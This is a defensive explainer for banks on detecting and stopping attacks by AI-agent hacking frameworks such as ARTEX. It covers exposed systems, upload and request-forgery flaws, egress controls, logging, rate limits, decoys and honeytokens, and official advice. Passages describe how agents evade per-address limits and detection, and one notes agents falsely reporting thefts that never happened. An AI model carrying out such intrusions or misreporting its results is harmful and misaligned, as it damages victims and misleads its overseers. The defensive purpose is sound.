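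By November there were many more consoles, some run by lawful testers, and a hosting company can't easily tell which ones without seeing their targets. An operator who loses a server can rent another and reinstall ARTEX the same day, this time hiding the console. Takedowns could interrupt a campaign like Storm-3358's and might preserve evidence of who was behind it, but they are unlikely to make ARTEX hard to get.

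## How can a bank detect and stop such an attack?

Criminals are unlikely to lose access to ARTEX soon, so banks have to be able to withstand attacks that use it. Storm-3358 relied on familiar flaws and free tools, so familiar defences should work against it. The group also had to find a system, break in, install a remote access tool and then move through the network, and a bank has a chance to stop it at each step.

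### Finding the exposed systems first

Microsoft's recommendations of 25 November, as Infosecurity Magazine lists them, start with an inventory of everything that faces the internet. Without one, a bank may leave a forgotten portal unrepaired. Microsoft advises first fixing the systems that lead to sensitive data or powerful accounts. At Harbour Savings, the invented lender, the little-used broker portal should have been among the first systems fixed, because its server held the password for the loans database.

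Forgotten systems seem to be a common way in. Four days after the FBI's notice, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, held an emergency briefing for more than 800 security chiefs and other specialists. Some of their organisations had already been hit. According to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, attackers had got in through forgotten systems, systems acquired in company takeovers, sign-up and password-reset pages, and keys leaked in public code.

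The easiest fix is often to switch a system off. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems calls this "defensive minimalism" in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Roth argues that agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can search even archived versions of a company's website, so obscurity no longer protects anyone. If brokers still need the portal, the bank can at least restrict it to approved partners with a login.

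### Closing the two flaws

The simplest fix for an unauthenticated file upload is to require a login. If new customers must send documents before they have an account, the bank can check each file's type and move the files to a separate system that never runs programs. Moving the files also keeps earlier applicants' documents out of reach if someone later breaks into the internet-facing server.

A bank can defend against server-side request forgery by letting the server contact only a short list of permitted destinations. If Harbour Savings' portal needs property valuations from three companies, the bank can list only those three, and a request for an internal address will fail. Internal systems should also require a login from other machines in the bank's network.

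The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says tools like ARTEX mostly exploit weak interfaces, default or leaked passwords, and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A bank has to test its own applications to find most of these, and software updates won't fix a flaw in a page that its own staff wrote.

The UK agency also advises removing useful details from error messages. ARTEX's planner can use a message explaining exactly why the server rejected a file to choose its next step, whereas "Upload failed" gives the agents no reason for the rejection.

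### Containing a break-in

Restricting outgoing connections may be the best single defence against what Storm-3358 did after breaking in. Microsoft recommends letting each web server connect only to the destinations it needs, so that a remote access tool on the server cannot reach its operator. Applying the same rule to connections between the web server and the bank's internal systems also limits what a forged request can reach. An attacker might still hide traffic inside a permitted service, but that takes more work.

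Microsoft also recommends endpoint protection, software that watches a computer for suspicious programs, on every internet-facing server. The software should be set to block these programs, since only reporting them leaves them running. In one case in the FBI notice, endpoint protection stopped attackers who tried several ways of moving to the servers that manage logins for a whole Windows network. The notice also describes attackers listing the Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's protection, presumably to attack those instead. A few unprotected servers could therefore undo much of the benefit.

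An unapproved remote access tool is harder to spot if the bank's own technicians use similar software. The bank can keep a list of approved tools and investigate any others. On a web server, whose programs rarely change, it can block every program that isn't approved. Such a block works even against a tool that no security company has seen before. ARTEX's agents also do little to hide at this stage. They install remote access tools with ordinary download programs and don't disguise their commands, @IT reports.

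A bank can restrict lateral movement by dividing its network into sections and giving each account only the access it needs. Harbour Savings' portal could have used a database account that retrieved only one application at a time, for the broker who submitted it, which would have made the stolen password much less useful. Employees should also need a second proof of identity to log in. A program can't approve a prompt on a phone, so Microsoft advises setting conditions for programs' accounts, such as accepting a login only from the expected server.

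Some evidence suggests that agents find these later stages harder. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 advanced models, and all of them broke into its test system. At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

But Ensign published those results in August, and models have improved quickly since. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The UK agency's Peter Haigh added that the tests don't show a model could evade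 a capable security team. A bank shouldn't count on the agents getting stuck, but it still has a good chance of detecting them.

### What an AI-run attack looks like

According to CafeF, Microsoft describes two signs of an AI-run scan: many kinds of request in a short time, and one technique retried in many variants. A conventional scanner also sends thousands of requests, but it works through a fixed list. If an AI agent's upload fails, the agent may change the file's name, then its type, then how it describes the file to the server, all within a few seconds.

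A third sign is a rapid move from one stage to the next. When an attempt succeeds, ARTEX immediately sends more agents to start the following stage, @IT reports. At Harbour Savings, a successful upload might be followed within seconds by a new program on the server and a login to the loans database. These events would normally appear in three separate logs, and each might look harmless by itself. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency therefore advises organisations to collect their logs in one place.

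Fixed signatures, which are known patterns such as a program's name in a web request, are much less reliable. ARTEX sometimes leaves one of two default labels in its requests. A bank should look for these labels because finding one is good evidence of an attack, but failing to find one does little to rule out an attack. Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying that attackers "can and do" vary such details along with their network addresses.

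An attacker can get around blocks or limits on individual addresses by using many of them. If Harbour Savings allowed 60 requests a minute from each address, an operator with 50 addresses could send 3,000 a minute without breaking the rule. The UK agency also recommends limits on each account and login session, which apply however many addresses the attacker uses. But the upload page that Storm-3358 exploited didn't require an account. For a page like that, the bank could limit the total number of uploads or add a test meant to tell people from programs, though some AI agents may pass it.

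### Why noise helps only if the response is fast

The UK agency says that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed". They produce heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find, which gives a bank many signs of an attack, but the bank still has to notice them in time. The three largest South Korean victims that published detection times took between 15 and 68 hours to detect the attacks. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an attack on Barracuda, a security company, that reached about 10 cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it, but the article gives no source for these figures.

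Responding to an alert also takes time. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Roth says, but the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. That might be soon enough to stop an intrusion that takes nearly three hours, but it would be too late in Microsoft's five-minute case. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for answering alerts and still start work after the data had gone. It concludes that systems should refuse improper requests for data before anyone has identified an attack.

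A bank can also make some decisions in advance, such as having its systems automatically disconnect any server where an unapproved program starts. Defenders can't automate as freely as attackers, though, because a mistake disrupts their own business. Dave Chismon of the UK agency suggests starting with the lowest-risk actions, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. These often involve only advising a person, which doesn't remove the hour of waiting.

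A bank can reasonably go further with the minor systems that ARTEX is good at attacking, and disconnect them when it suspects an attack. If Harbour Savings disconnects its broker portal by mistake, some loan applications arrive late. Disconnecting the payment system by mistake would be far worse. Attackers could provoke shutdowns, but someone who wants money gains fairly little from a few hours without a broker portal.

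Responding quickly can also conflict with investigating the attack. The FBI advises organisations to save logs and other evidence before cancelling stolen logins, but not to let this delay urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. A bank can realistically do both within minutes only if its logs are already being copied somewhere safe.

Outside help may also be slow to arrive. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that specialist investigators can be overbooked when many organisations are attacked at once, so a bank should agree terms with one beforehand.

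### Does deception work?

Microsoft recommends decoy systems, delays and false successes. A decoy looks valuable but contains nothing of use. It draws agents away from real systems and alerts the bank. If a decoy deliberately takes 30 seconds to answer, an agent that waits for each reply can make only two attempts a minute.

A bank can exploit the way ARTEX decides that it has finished by giving it a false success. Harbour Savings could put a database of invented loan applications behind a portal that looks neglected. Agents told to copy customer records would copy these, record a success and perhaps stop. The agents in Check Point's study made a similar mistake without being tricked when they reported thefts that had never happened.

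The UK agency also suggests honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Harbour Savings could leave one in the portal's settings file, where the worker agent found the real password. Anyone who tries the fake password is almost certainly an intruder, so an attempt to use it is a clearer sign of an attack than a burst of traffic, which might come from a busy afternoon.

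There is reasonable evidence that agents fall for decoys. In research that the security company Horizon3 published in June, 21 AI models did so 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. If each decoy had an independent 78.5% chance of catching an agent, three decoys would all fail only about 1% of the time. The real failure rate would probably be higher, because a model that recognises one decoy may well recognise the others.

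There is less evidence from real attacks. @IT reports that Microsoft found deception reduced attack traffic and gave accurate alerts, but its summary includes no figures. Amazon's decoys collected ARTEX agents' own records for a month, which is good evidence that the agents can't reliably recognise a decoy, but doesn't show how many real targets escaped as a result.

By Horizon3's own figures, the models avoided the bait more than a fifth of the time, and the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, accepts that a capable attacker may see through it. He therefore overstated the case when he told The Straits Times that good deception and a fast response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete".

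False successes are probably the most fragile of these methods. Agents can test what they steal, as the certificate thief's agents did, so they might reject a database of obviously invented customers. An operator who finds the records are worthless can send the agents back with better instructions. According to Help Net Security, the Cloud Security Alliance warns that deception will have to keep changing as attackers' tools change.

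### The FBI's advice and the UK agency's

The FBI's notice of 13 November covers only ARTEX, and much of it lists what attackers have done with the tool. The list includes both flaws that Storm-3358 exploited, so a bank can use it to check its defences. According to summaries by Legal 500 and Soha, much of the advice concerns cloud accounts and the permissions of outside applications, which suits attacks like the one through ConnectWise. But the FBI also recommends watching partner and employee portals for unusual activity and restricting administrators' pages to trusted networks.

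The UK agency's post of 24 November covers the whole class of tools and gives more advice on surviving a flood of automated requests. It recommends limits on requests and new accounts, tests for automated visitors, and honeytokens. Neither summary of the FBI's advice mentions deception such as honeytokens. Both agencies want organisations to know what they have connected to the internet. The UK advice is probably the better starting point for a bank worried about an upload page on its own server. A bank that keeps its data in Microsoft's cloud needs the FBI's advice as well.

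The UK agency also warns that future tools may be designed for stealth. Suppose an attack on Harbour Savings takes 6,000 requests. At 600 requests a minute, it would last 10 minutes and stand out in the bank's logs. Slowing it to one request every 30 seconds would stretch it to 50 hours and make it look much more like ordinary use. The bank would then have more time to respond, but only if something alerted it.

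But an operator could divide the work between 100 addresses, each sending one request every 30 seconds, and finish in half an hour. Stealth might therefore slow attackers less than defenders hope. Looking for bursts from a single address could stop working fairly soon, whereas closing an upload page or planting a honeytoken doesn't depend on the attacker sending requests in bursts.

### What have Southeast Asian authorities advised?

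Singapore has published relevant advice, though much of it predates ARTEX. In April, its Cyber Security Agency told organisations to fix critical flaws immediately and to strictly control test systems or disconnect them from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore firms urged to shore up cybersecurity*. Crafty Falcon later usually broke into Indian lenders through test systems. Malay Mail's *Singapore sounds alarm on AI cyber threat* (2026) reports that the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, also told financial institutions in April to find and fix their weaknesses.

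The central bank went further in July and began requiring key financial institutions to use advanced AI models to look for ways into their critical internet-facing systems, according to CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions*. This may be the most useful rule in the region against a campaign like Storm-3358's, since it could help banks find weaknesses before attackers do. But it could miss systems that a bank doesn't class as critical, which might include the kinds of broker and employee systems that the attackers in South Korea got into.

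Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also scans the internet-facing systems of companies in 11 critical sectors, including banking. In The Straits Times' *Singapore shifts cyber strategy after UNC3886 attacks, deploys AI security tools*, the agency's chief executive, Gwenda Fong, compares this to walking past flats to see whether doors and windows are open. The agency doesn't try to get in, so it might find a forgotten portal but miss an upload page written by the bank's own staff.

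On 3 December, the central bank said it had placed the financial sector on heightened alert, according to The Business Times' *UOB-Kay Hian and Azalea hit by data breaches*. Thieves had taken data on about 85,000 people from the brokerage UOB Kay Hian and about 87,000 from the investment manager Azalea. The central bank noted a worldwide rise in breaches by attackers with AI tools, but no source connects either theft to ARTEX or Storm-3358. CNA's *UOB Kay Hian, Azalea customers' assets safe following cybersecurity incidents* reports that the data stolen from UOB Kay Hian came from systems for opening accounts and sending statements, so minor systems may have been the problem there too.

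None of this advice is specifically about ARTEX, and all of it comes from Singapore. Central banks and cyber agencies elsewhere in Southeast Asia may have warned banks privately, but no warning from them appears in the coverage of the campaign.

### Which measures need a new product?

Companies that sell security products wrote much of the advice on ARTEX. Microsoft's examples of deception tools include its own Sentinel Deception, and Fastly recommends its own firewall and traffic protection. The advice may still be sound, since government agencies with nothing to sell recommend many of the same measures. But a bank can do a good deal with the tools it already has.

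| Measure | What the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Switch off unused systems | Staff time and someone with the authority to decide |
| Repair upload pages and restrict what servers fetch | Developers' time |
| Restrict outgoing connections | Usually a firewall it already owns |
| Plant honeytokens | A fake password and an alert when someone tries it |
| Block suspicious programs on every server | Endpoint protection, which many banks already have |
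| Detect bursts across many systems | Central logging, often a paid product, and people to watch it |
| Run frequent AI penetration tests | A paid service or free tool, and staff to repair what it finds |

Buying new defences can also be slow. The Cloud Security Alliance says one of the hardest problems for defenders is a purchasing process that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks. A bank could repair an upload page and restrict a server's outgoing connections while it waits for approval.
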